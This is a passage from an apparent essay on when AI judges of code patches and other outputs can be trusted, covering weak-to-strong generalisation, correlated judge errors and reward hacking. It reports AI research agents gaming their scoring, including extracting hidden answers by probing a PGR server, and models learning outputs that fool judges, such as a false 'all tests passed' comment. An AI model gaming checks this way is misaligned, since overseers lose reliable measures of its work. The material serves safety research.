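Partitioned supervision doesn't help with a judge that only accepts or rejects patches, because ruling out one of two options gives the answer. It would suit a judge that has to say which of four components caused a failure, when the engineer responsible for each component can say only whether it was hers. Even then, the company could find the right answer by asking up to three of the engineers about the same failure. Since it takes about 3.4 exclusions to match one right answer, partitioned supervision would save the engineers little time, if any. Its advantage is that it needs only one specialist for each question, which matters when several can't easily look at the same case. But it doesn't help when the knowledge needed to answer a question doesn't exist. And if no engineer understands one of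 the components, the company can no longer draw the excluded options evenly.

### How far this evidence meets the internalist requirement

Internalists require a reason to think the judge is reliable, and this requirement has four versions that differ in strength. How well test results satisfy each version depends on the question being judged.

| What the developer needs | Questions like those in a sound test | Questions nobody can check |
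|---|---|---|
| She knows that the judge is reliable. | She can, if it is in fact reliable. | Only if she can dismiss the rival hypothesis, and for most AI judges she can't. |
| She justifiably believes that it is reliable. | Yes, after enough tests. | Only if she has good independent grounds for thinking the rival unlikely. |
| She has evidence that it is reliable. | Yes. | She has some, but it may not be enough to justify belief. |
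| She could find such evidence. | Yes, by running the test. | She can find more indirect evidence, but no direct test. |

Questions that experts can answer and the developer can't fall between the two columns. A sandwiching experiment on them could in principle meet all four strengths, but only for the method, people and kind of question it tests. The results so far mostly count against relying on people to notice a model's mistakes by talking to it or looking things up.

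The developer has some reason to trust her judge on questions nobody can check. In the example with the three hypotheses, a perfect score raised the chance that the judge was reliable on all patches from 30% to 75%, which is too large a change to ignore. But that still leaves a one in four chance that the judge is unreliable on the patches nobody can check, so she isn't justified in simply believing that it is reliable. To become much more confident, she would need to know something about how the judge works, as we do with the calculator, or find that the most likely connections between checkability and accuracy are absent.

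She may still be justified in using some of the verdicts. Suppose that 99% of accepted patches are good if the judge is reliable everywhere, as in Case A, and 88% if it is reliable only where someone can check, as with the hard patches in Case C. An accepted patch that nobody can check then has about a 96% chance of being good. If rejecting a patch does no harm, she can responsibly use an accepted one when a bad patch would do at most about 25 times as much harm as a good one would do good. This is enough for the hobbyist's game, but far from enough for the infusion pump.

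## What follows when a strong model learns from an unreliable teacher

A developer who has no reliable judge for hard patches can try to train one. Suppose her engineers label some of these patches as good or bad, but are right only 60% of the time. If weak-to-strong generalisation works well enough, a capable model trained on their labels will be much more accurate than the engineers and can serve as the reliable judge she lacked.

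### How to measure what the student gains

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the standard experiment at OpenAI. A small model, the teacher, stands in for human supervisors. A much larger one, the student, stands in for a future model that people can't supervise well. The experiment has four steps:

1. Train the small model on questions with the right answers.
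2. Have it label a new set of questions.
3. Train the large model on those labels.
4. Train another copy of the large model on the right answers instead. Its accuracy is the ceiling, the best that the student could be expected to reach.

The result is the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the gap between teacher and ceiling that the student closes:

PGR = (student − teacher)/(ceiling − teacher).

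If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A student that matches its teacher scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

A high PGR doesn't mean a student is reliable. If the ceiling were 62%, a student that reached it would have a PGR of 1 and still be wrong on 38% of questions. Calculating a PGR also requires ground truth, because all three accuracies depend on it.

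### Results on three kinds of task

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. The table shows the results of simply training students on their teachers' labels.

| Task | What the models had to do | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Answer yes-or-no questions on such things as ethics, science and common sense | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, and often above 0.5 for the largest students |
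| Chess puzzles | Find the best move | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, but sometimes above 0.4 when teacher and student were close in size |
| Reward modelling | Predict which of two chatbot responses people preferred | Usually about 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 |

Students outperformed their teachers almost everywhere. But they gained least on reward modelling, which is the task most like an AI judge's work.

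Burns and colleagues got much better results on the language tasks by adding an auxiliary confidence loss, which rewards students for confidence in their own answers. The student trains towards a mixture of the teacher's label and its own current answer, rounded to yes or no. For the largest students, the weight on their own answer rose to three quarters. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the median PGR rose from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. The method helped little, or did harm, when teacher and student were close in size. It also relied on knowing that half the right answers were "yes". For other data, Burns and colleagues suggest estimating that share from the teacher's labels, but a teacher that accepts too many bad patches would make the estimate too high.

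They also tried a series of increasingly large models, each labelling data for the next, much like the chain of handovers in plans to automate alignment research. This improved the results in chess, made only a small difference on the language tasks, and made no difference in reward modelling.

### Copying the teacher's mistakes

A student trained to match its teacher's labels might learn to predict what the teacher would say rather than what is true. This happened to some extent. Students' rate of agreement with their teachers was often higher than the teachers' accuracy, which is possible only if the students copied some mistakes. Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones.

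Students also copied their teachers more as training went on. When the gap in size was large, a student's accuracy often rose and then fell, even within its first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have given a PGR about 15 percentage points higher than the one at the end of training. Burns and colleagues call this "cheating" because only someone with the right answers can identify that moment.

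How much a student copies its teacher's mistakes depends on what kind of mistakes they are. Burns and colleagues created sets of labels that were equally accurate but contained different errors. Students became far more accurate than the labels when the errors were random, but improved very little when the errors were easy for them to reproduce. In an extreme test, they added to every question a sentence giving the teacher's opinion of the answer. The average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from around 0.2 to 0.002, and even with the confidence loss it fell from around 0.8 to 0.05.

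The analogy with human supervision has a serious problem. The students in these experiments had little practice imitating small models, but future models will have read enormous amounts of human writing and may be very good at predicting human mistakes. A judge trained on engineers' labels might then be right only where the engineers were right, which is one version of the rival hypothesis about checkable questions.

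### Why a student can surpass its teacher

Burns and colleagues suggest that a student can outperform its teacher because it already has most of the knowledge it needs. A model that can write complicated code can probably also tell whether code follows its instructions, so the labels only need to indicate which question to answer. But the student may have seen much of the material in human writing, and future models could not learn things that no human knows in this way. To reduce this problem, Burns and colleagues also tested image models whose initial training used no labels. An older model, AlexNet, classified 56.6% of the images correctly, and a student trained on its labels classified 64.2% correctly. The ceiling was 74.9%, so the PGR was about 0.42. Having seen the answers before therefore doesn't fully explain why students outperform their teachers.

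*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) explains how a student can correct labels by comparing similar cases. The theory assumes that most wrongly labelled examples have many correctly labelled neighbours. Suppose there are nine patches that the student treats alike, and each label has an independent 70% chance of being right. The majority label will be right about 90% of the time, so a student that follows it will be more accurate than its teacher. But if the engineers misjudge every patch that touches the login system, the neighbours' labels will be wrong too, and the student will learn the mistake.

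Another account depends on mistakes that the student is unable to copy. Charikar and colleagues proved the main result in 2024, and Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, extended it to other measures of error. Suppose the models give each patch a numerical score, and the student can learn only certain patterns of scores. Training moves it to the pattern closest to the teacher's scores. If the true scores also form one of the patterns it can learn, and the student is a simple linear model, Pythagoras's theorem gives

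student's error = teacher's error − disagreement between them,

where each quantity is an average squared difference. If the teacher's error is 5 and the disagreement is 2, the student's error is 3. For a broader class of models, the student's error is at most this large. The result is remarkable because a developer can measure the disagreement without knowing any right answers. She still has to know that the truth is within the student's reach.

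Other theories assume that the student has some further advantage. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) sorts them by what that advantage is: the student can represent more than the teacher, its training penalises complicated solutions more heavily, or its training stops before it has learned the teacher's errors. The paper then examines whether a student with none of these advantages could still surpass its teacher. The theories are compatible, and different ones may apply to different tasks, so it is hard to predict from any of them how a new judge will perform.

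### What limits the student

Yao and colleagues point out that a student can improve on its teacher only by disagreeing with it, but training on the teacher's labels reduces disagreement. They prove that the student's gain cannot exceed a constant times the square root of the disagreement that remains. They also trained models to pick the less harmful of two responses and found that longer training made students agree more with their teachers. One student, GPT-2-XL, eventually became less accurate than its much smaller teacher, which was right 90.95% of the time. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, found a similar pattern in a mathematical model of two neural networks. When data were plentiful, the student first corrected the teacher's labels, but further training could make the student worse.

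The student's accuracy also depends on the teacher's. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, studied simple networks in which the student's error shrinks in proportion to the square of the teacher's, so halving the teacher's error would cut the student's by three quarters. This is the best rate an earlier general result allows, so even in this favourable case a student with an imperfect teacher still makes errors.

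One response is to train only on the labels that deserve trust. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes identifying the correct labels as the key challenge for this approach. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trains the strong model to predict whether it can answer a question. The model learns from its own answer when it predicts that it can, and from the teacher's label when it predicts that it can't. But it learns to make these predictions on questions with known answers, then has to make them on new and harder ones. The method therefore relies on an inference from checkable questions to uncheckable ones, just as a test of the finished judge would.

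### AI agents search for better methods

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports the best result so far, from an experiment in which AI agents did the research. The task was to predict which of two chat responses people preferred. Two human researchers first spent seven days refining four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. Each copy had its own workspace and a slightly different starting idea, and they shared results on a forum. They had no access to the right answers, but they could send predictions to a server that returned a PGR.

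Some of their methods used ideas from the theories above. Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe two of these in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full paper on the experiment. One favoured examples whose neighbours had the same label and trained the student on the best half, reaching 0.75. The other estimated how likely the teacher was to be wrong about each example and combined this with the strong model's own predictions to correct the labels, reaching 0.78.

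The agents also tried to game the task. On maths questions, one agent found that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. On coding questions, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Others trained models from many random starting points and kept whichever scored best. Agents also extracted right answers from the server by changing a single prediction and seeing whether the PGR went up. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries.

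Even without cheating, 0.97 probably overstates how good the best method is, because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and keep what scored well. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made their test data part of the search. The researchers also tried the methods on new tasks, adjusting only the methods' settings, which is a fairer test. The best method achieved a PGR of 0.94 in maths and 0.47 in coding, about twice the human baseline for coding. The second-best achieved 0.75 in maths but made the student worse at coding.

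Anthropic then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with the infrastructure it uses to train its products. The improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the paper, the method tested was the label-correcting one, which had scored 0.78. Wen and colleagues think Sonnet's own judgments were too weak to correct the labels, perhaps because they asked it to choose immediately, without reasoning. This single trial doesn't show that the other methods would fail too, but it does show that a good PGR on one pair of models is weak evidence about another pair.

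The agents succeeded because they had a score to improve that was based on ground truth. A company whose patches nobody can check couldn't run such a search on them. It would have to use a method that worked elsewhere and hope it carried over, as Anthropic did with Sonnet. Anthropic hopes that methods that work across many fields could eventually train AI researchers to evaluate work with no clear score, but the coding and production results suggest this is still some way off.

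### Making a judge reliable and knowing that it is

A birdwatcher can learn to recognise robins from a field guide in which a third of the captions are wrong, provided that the errors are scattered and most pictures of robins are labelled correctly. She may end up naming birds more accurately than the guide does. Weak-to-strong generalisation shows that AI judges can likewise become more reliable than whatever trained them, and that their reliability need not come from a source that someone has already certified.

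The experiments support this conclusion less strongly than they may seem to, because Burns and colleagues trained the teachers on right answers, which a company's engineers may not have for the hardest patches. They also compared students with ground truth many times while developing their methods, though they held out their largest model and about half of the language datasets. As in sandwiching, the experimenters had right answers that the supervisor lacked, and Burns and colleagues note that nobody will have them for tasks that humans can't evaluate.

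A reliabilist can use the result to illustrate her theory. If a student is right about 95% of hard patches, its verdicts can justify a developer's beliefs even though it learned from engineers who were right about only 60%. The justification depends on how reliable the student's verdicts are on this kind of patch, not on whether training on poor labels usually works. The developer does have a possible defeater, because she knows that the teacher was unreliable, which is a natural reason to doubt the student. The experiments weaken that reason by showing that students often outdo their teachers, but they do not remove it, since students can also copy their teachers' mistakes or do worse. So even if the developer knows this research, a reliabilist who takes defeaters seriously may still deny that she is justified until she learns more about her own student.

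An internalist will ask what reason the developer has to think that her student is one of the successes. Suppose she knows that the engineers are right 60% of the time and that the ceiling is 80%. Her student would be right 62% of the time with the PGR of 0.1 that was typical of reward modelling, and 76% of the time with the 0.8 that the confidence loss achieved on language tasks. Published results leave her with a range at least that wide, and in practice she would not know the ceiling.

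Li and Cai (2026) prove in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that the developer cannot, in general, narrow the range by studying the labels and the student without any right answers, even with unlimited unlabelled data. They describe two possible worlds in which the teacher gives the same labels and the student learns the same thing from them. In terms of patches, suppose the teacher gives higher scores to longer patches and the student is unable to take length into account. In one world, longer patches are better, so ignoring length makes the student worse than its teacher, with an average squared error of 4.25 against the teacher's 3.25. In the other, longer patches are worse, so ignoring length helps, and the student's error is 8.25 against the teacher's 11.25. Since everything the developer can observe is the same in both worlds, she can't tell whether training improved on the teacher. The rule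 that the student improves on its teacher by as much as the two disagree fails here because the truth depends on length, which the student can't take into account.

Their proof concerns linear models that predict numbers, so it doesn't rule out finding useful clues in large language models. Burns and colleagues suggest consistency as one such clue, since a student that has learned the truth should not contradict itself. But a student that has learned to predict its engineers' opinions could also be consistent if their opinions are consistent.

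Li and Cai also show that a limited number of right answers can settle the matter. A similar point holds for verdicts that only accept or reject. Suppose the student and the engineers disagree on 20% of patches. Exactly one of them is right about each of these, so the student could be anything from 20 percentage points more accurate than the engineers to 20 points less. If the company thoroughly investigates 100 of these patches, drawn at random, and finds that the student was right about 80, the student is probably about 12 points more accurate than the engineers (0.2 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.12). The company doesn't have to investigate any patch on which they agree. This result would satisfy an internalist that the student is better than its teachers, but not that it is good enough to rely on, because they may still share many mistakes. And if no investigation can settle who is right about the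 disputed patches, the company can count the disagreements but can't find out how many the student got right.

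## What agreement and disagreement among judges can show

A developer can count how often two judges disagree, even on patches that nobody can check. She could use these counts to estimate the judges' accuracy without knowing the right answers, but how much she can learn depends mainly on how the judges' errors are related.

### What disagreement rules out

Suppose two judges each accept or reject 100 patches and give different verdicts on 30. Exactly one judge is wrong about each of those 30, so they made at least 30 errors between them and can't both be more than 85% accurate. One judge could be right about all 100, but the other would then be right about only 70.

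Disagreement sets no useful lower limit on the judges' accuracy, because both could be wrong about any number of the 70 patches on which they agree. If they are wrong about all 70 and each is right about half of the other 30, each is right only 15% of the time. If they agreed on all 100 patches, they would have the same score, but it could be anything from 0 to 100.

### An alarm that needs no right answers

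Corrada-Emmanuel builds a warning system on this reasoning in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025). He offers it as a partial answer to the regress of judges, which he calls "infinite monitoring chains". The developer first sets a standard, such as 90% accuracy for every judge. A program then checks whether, given the judges' verdicts, they would all meet the standard under any possible answer key. If they would not, an alarm sounds. In the example above, it would sound for a standard of 90% but not for one of 85%.

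The program can work with counts instead of trying every possible set of answers. Two judges divide the patches into four groups: those accepted by both, by only the first, by only the second, and by neither. The unknowns are the numbers of good patches in each group. Each judge's score is a sum of such numbers, and the standard sets its minimum. Finding numbers that satisfy these limits is a linear programming problem, which computers solve routinely. The same approach works with more judges or more kinds of verdict.

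A cruder version uses only each judge's totals. It can miss a great deal, because if two judges each accept 50 patches, their totals are consistent with both being perfect, even if they never accept the same patch.

*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (2025), also by Corrada-Emmanuel, applies the cruder version to two graders who compared 25 pairs of chatbot responses. One preferred the first response 5 times and the second 10 times, and called 10 ties. The other's totals were 4, 18 and 3. He reports that the alarm would sound for any standard above 46% on each kind of verdict, but this figure seems to be wrong. If the correct totals were 6, 15 and 4, both graders could have been right about at least two thirds of each kind. Each grader did fall below 50% on at least one kind of verdict when compared with human experts, but their totals alone aren't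 enough to show this.

If the calculation is right, then whenever the alarm sounds, at least one judge has fallen below the standard on those questions. The alarm doesn't show which one; Corrada-Emmanuel compares it to a smoke alarm, which doesn't locate the fire. The result also depends on every question having a right answer. The human experts who compared chatbot responses for the same benchmark agreed only about 80% of the time, so an alarm there might mean that some questions have no right answer.

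The guarantee also covers only the judges' scores on a particular set of questions, which may differ from their general reliability. Two judges that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, will disagree on 18 of 100 patches on average. But about a quarter of the time they will disagree on more than 20, which will trigger an alarm set at 90%. With 10,000 patches, the alarm would almost never sound.

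The alarm's silence doesn't show that the judges met the standard. Two copies of a judge that is right 60% of the time would never set it off, whatever the standard. The alarm is most useful to someone who trusts judges by default, because it can give her a defeater without any ground truth. Once it sounds, she can't justifiably believe that both judges met the standard, and she has some reason to doubt each of them.

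### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Statistical methods can estimate how accurate each judge is, but they need further assumptions. The simplest methods assume that the judges' errors are independent, meaning that among patches that are equally good or bad, one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

Suppose that each judge errs equally often on good and bad patches, and that two judges have accuracies a and b. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on a share ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) of patches. If we write x = 2a − 1 and y = 2b − 1 for how far each judge is from guessing, this becomes

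2 × (share on which they agree) − 1 = xy.

Adding a third judge, with z defined in the same way, turns one equation with two unknowns into three equations with three unknowns. Suppose the first and second judges agree on 86% of patches, the first and third on 59%, and the second and third on 58%. Then xy = 0.72, xz = 0.18 and yz = 0.16, so x² = 0.72 × 0.18/0.16 = 0.81. This gives x = 0.9, which means the first judge is right 95% of the time. The second is right 90% of the time and the third only 60%, so the developer has identified the poor judge without checking any patches.

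Accuracies of 5%, 10% and 40% would produce the same agreement, so she must also assume that most of the judges do better than guessing. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, extend the method to judges that err at different rates on good and bad cases. They report competitive results on real data where the errors were not quite independent.

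Logical constraints can also help estimate accuracy. If one program labels an animal a cat and another labels it a dog, at least one is wrong. In *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) used such constraints, along with agreement between programs, to estimate accuracy to within a few percent on four real datasets. But "accept" and "reject" verdicts on unrelated patches can't contradict one another in this way.

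When errors are not independent, the estimates can be badly wrong. Three copies of a judge that is right 60% of the time always agree, so the formula would give each an accuracy of 100%. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove that if errors may depend on one another in any way, we can't determine from verdicts alone what share of cases is truly positive. Any pattern of verdicts could also have come from judges whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Assuming that good patches receive at least as many acceptances as bad ones doesn't help, because the numbers could be equal.

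Outside evidence narrows the range. Suppose tests show that a judge accepts at least 90% of good patches and rejects at least 90% of bad ones. If it accepts 80% of the company's patches, the bounds that Chen and colleagues derive imply that between 78% and 89% of them are good. These bounds apply even if errors aren't independent, as long as the test results also hold for the company's patches.

### How often judges share their errors

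Majority voting also works best when errors are independent. If three independent judges are each right 90% of the time, the majority will be wrong in 2.8% of cases (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). If their errors always coincide, it will be wrong in 10%, the same as a single judge.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine judges from seven model families. In the first two tasks, the judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. In the third, they chose the likelier of two hypotheses, and in the fourth, the better of two chatbot responses.

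| Task | Majority of nine judges | Best single judge | Majority if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Likelier hypothesis | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Better response | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

For the first three tasks, the predictions in the last column allow for some questions being harder than others. A company without the right answers couldn't use the best judge instead, because it wouldn't know which judge was best.

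Kohli converts the overlap in errors into an effective number of independent votes, n/(1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. On the first task r was 0.39, so nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. If r stayed the same, adding more judges could not raise that number above about 2.6. The formula measures how much information the votes carry, and it doesn't mean that two judges would do as well as nine.

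When the judges were unanimous on the first task, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with the 0.02% expected if their errors were independent. A verdict counted as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators, and some of the sentences were ambiguous. But the chatbot comparisons had fixed answers, and there the nine judges' votes were equivalent to only 2.0 independent votes.

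More recent models are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap more. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), Hossain, Yousefi and Lim had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge 400 pairs of responses. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. For three judges that were each right 92% of the time and had this correlation, the formula for estimating accuracy from agreement would give about 97%.

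Using judges from different companies didn't make their errors more independent. The average correlation between errors was 0.42 for leading models from different providers and 0.40 for three of Google's Gemini models. The errors of five small open-weight models were much less correlated with those of the leading models (0.07). Adding these five to six leading models doubled the panel's effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the majority of GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second dataset, where the leading models did less well, the mixed panel did best. Independent errors are therefore valuable, but adding weak judges can reduce a panel's accuracy more than their independence improves it.

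Goel, Strüber and colleagues compared 130 models on multiple-choice questions in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). They found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers, and that the difficulty of the questions explained little of this. They counted only overlap beyond what the models' accuracy would produce, because two independent models that are each 90% accurate will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong.

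A judge can also share errors with the system it is judging. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark other models' answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for the models' accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the small Qwen model scored 41%. A judge reviewing a code patch may similarly miss faults that it would have introduced itself.

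More complex ways of combining votes have helped little so far. On Kohli's first task, a standard method that estimates each judge's error rates from agreement was right 70.7% of the time, slightly less often than a simple majority. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) models dependence between judges, which most earlier methods don't. But Hossain and colleagues tried two ways of allowing for shared errors and found no improvement over majority voting on factuality and code tasks.

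The right answer is often among the votes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best model. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

### Judges that agree with one another more than with people

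In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) studied 42 judges on two sets of questions and answers in Indian languages. For one set, three people and five of the judges rated 1,182 answers about health, finance and everyday life. The table gives the average correlation between two raters' scores.

| What they rated | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
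| Quality of the language | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Whether the answer met the task's checkable requirements | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

On the first two criteria, which Mukherjee and colleagues class as subjective, the judges agreed with one another about as much as people did. But their agreement with people was only 58% and 66% of the agreement among people, compared with 88% on the checkable criterion.

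Averaging more judges brought the scores closer to people's, but each added judge helped less. Mukherjee and colleagues project that no number of judges would match a single person on the subjective criteria, whereas two were enough on the checkable one. However, they had only one checkable criterion, and the gap between judges and people varied greatly by language, almost disappearing in Telugu.

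As in the study of Rwandan health workers' questions, the judges may have been right where they differed from people. But if a company wants to give answers that people would rate highly, agreement among its judges is weak evidence that it has succeeded.

### When agreement supports a verdict

Coherentists, who hold that beliefs can justify one another, need agreement to count as evidence of truth, and it often does. Suppose that three judges are each right 90% of the time on both good and bad patches, that five in six patches are good, and that all three judges accept a patch. If their errors are independent, the chance that the patch is bad is about 0.03%. If the judges are in effect copies of one another, it is 2.2%. A developer who thinks there is a one in ten chance that the judges are copies should put the chance of a bad patch at 0.3%, about ten times the figure for independent judges.

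Adding more judges can make her less confident. Suppose she has 100 such judges, with the same one in ten chance that they are all copies, and all 100 accept the patch. Independent judges this accurate would almost never be unanimous, because about ten of them would be wrong about any given patch. So their unanimity is overwhelming evidence that they are copies, and the chance that the patch is bad rises to 2.2%.

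The developer thus needs a reason other than her judges' agreement to think that their errors are independent, since judges with the same blind spots also agree. She can measure how much their errors overlap on patches with known answers, and Hossain and colleagues suggest using a small trusted sample for this. To apply the result to patches nobody can check, she has to assume the overlap is the same there, much as she would have to assume that a judge's accuracy carries over.

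She may have better grounds for thinking her sources are independent if they work in different ways. A misleading comment in the code might cause a language model to misjudge a patch, but it won't affect a test that runs the patch and checks the result. She can know this from how the two methods work, before comparing any of their verdicts. The two are less independent if the same model wrote the test, because the test may omit a case that the model also overlooks as a judge.

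For a reliabilist, justification depends on whether the judges' errors are in fact independent. If they are, accepting only patches that all three judges accept is a very reliable policy, even if nobody knows why. An internalist will ask what reason the developer has to believe that the errors are independent. Even a small doubt about this can change whether she should use a patch. If a bad patch does 500 times as much harm as a good one does good, she must again be about 99.8% sure that a patch is good before using it. She could be that sure if all three judges accepted the patch and she knew them to be independent, but with a one in ten chance that they are copies of one another, she can be only 99.7% sure.

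## Whether a judge stays reliable when models are trained to satisfy it

Tests of a judge and comparisons between judges both use a fixed set of outputs. But when a company uses a judge's verdicts to select outputs or train a model, it changes which outputs it gets. The judge's error rates on last month's patches may then poorly predict its error rates on patches from a model that has since learned what the judge accepts.

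### Sampling until the judge accepts

Suppose a judge accepts 95% of good outputs and 1% of bad ones. If a share p of the outputs is good, the share of accepted outputs that are bad is

0.01(1 − p)/(0.95p + 0.01(1 − p)).

If a judge accepts 95% of good outputs and 1% of bad ones, and half of all outputs are good, about 1% of the outputs it accepts are bad. When only one in 1,000 outputs is good, about 91% of those it accepts are bad. Out of 100,000 outputs, it accepts 95 of the 100 good ones and 999 of the 99,900 bad ones. The judge's two error rates are the same in both cases, and its overall accuracy is higher in the second (99% rather than 97%), because nearly all the outputs are bad and it rejects nearly all bad outputs.

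*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives a similar formula for models that solve maths problems, and points out that the risk depends on how often the model is right, not on how many solutions it produces. Repeated sampling still increases the number of bad outputs the company uses. If coding agents make one attempt at each of 1,000 tasks this hard, the judge will accept about 11 patches, ten of them bad. If they keep trying until it accepts something, which takes about 91 attempts per task, the company will have 1,000 accepted patches, about 913 of them bad.

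Real work mixes easy and hard tasks, as in the model of resampling in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). Suppose that half of all attempts are good on 900 of the 1,000 tasks, but only one attempt in 1,000 is good on the other 100. If the agents retry each task until the judge accepts a patch, about 101 of the accepted patches will be bad, 91 of them from the hard tasks. If the company instead abandons any task after five rejected attempts, it will get about 871 patches, of which only 14 are bad. The company can apply this limit without knowing which tasks are hard.

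Asking the same judge again may not help. In an example from *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), 40% of a model's answers are right, and the judge mistakenly approves most of the wrong ones three times out of four. If the developer relies on a single verdict for each answer, 56% of the answers she accepts are right. If she takes the majority of many verdicts on each answer, only 50% are, because a wrong answer that the judge usually approves will almost always win the majority.

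### How training finds a judge's blind spots

The judge's error rates stay the same in these examples, but training can raise them. A false acceptance rate of 1% is an average over many kinds of bad output, and the judge may accept some kinds every time.

Suppose that 1% of a model's bad outputs contain a confident comment saying that all tests passed. The judge always accepts these and always rejects other bad outputs. It accepts 95% of good outputs, and the ones it rejects are random. The company trains the model in rounds. After each round, the model produces each kind of output in proportion to how often the judge accepted it in the round before. If half the outputs are good at the start, training goes like this:

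| Rounds of training | Outputs that are good | Outputs the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 48% |
| 1 | 99% | 95% |
| 50 | 88% | 96% |
| 90 | 50% | 98% |
| 150 | 4% | 99.8% |

The first round helps a lot by removing the bad outputs that the judge can recognise. Every bad output that remains has the misleading comment, so the false acceptance rate has gone from 1% to 100% although the judge hasn't changed. This hardly matters at first, because bad outputs are rare. But the judge accepts them slightly more often than good ones, so each further round makes them more common, and the judge's score rises throughout.

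A test before training could easily miss the problem, because a random sample of 300 outputs would include only one or two with the comment. *Chasing the Tail* reaches a similar conclusion theoretically, tracing the problem to a judge's errors among the highest-scoring outputs, which are rare until training makes them common.

Real training is messier than this, but researchers have often seen reward hacking, in which models learn to score well in ways their developers did not intend. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reviews recent cases and finds that more capable models do this in more sophisticated ways.

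### Rising scores and falling quality

The clearest measurements come from training with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. A judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In *Rubric Dropout*, a study led by researchers at the AI data company Scale AI, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model this way on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the model on 1,000 separate medical prompts with rubrics written by physicians. GPT-4o-mini marked these answers, as did the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6, which played no part in training.

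Both judges' scores rose at first. Claude's peaked at 31.2% at about step 240 and then began to fall, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. In a second experiment, on science questions, Claude's score fell about 22 points from its peak. By then the model was filling its answers with repeated headings and placeholder lists, which met criteria about structure but added little content.

Claude's verdicts aren't ground truth either. Yang and colleagues argue that a constant bias in Claude would shift its scores up or down but couldn't make them fall while GPT-4o-mini's rose. They acknowledge that Claude's errors might change as the trained model changes, though the repetitive answers make this explanation less likely. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this problem by giving a judge known biases and studying how training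 exploits them.

Yang and colleagues' remedy is to leave out a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step, so that a trick that satisfies one criterion isn't always rewarded. Scale Labs (2026) announced it in September as a one-line fix with virtually no overhead. With half the criteria left out, Claude's average score late in training was 2.0 points higher on medicine and 7.0 points higher on science. The remedy slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the remedy. The medical gain could be chance, because Yang and colleagues ran nearly every configuration only once, and when they repeated one with a smaller model, the two runs differed by about three points.

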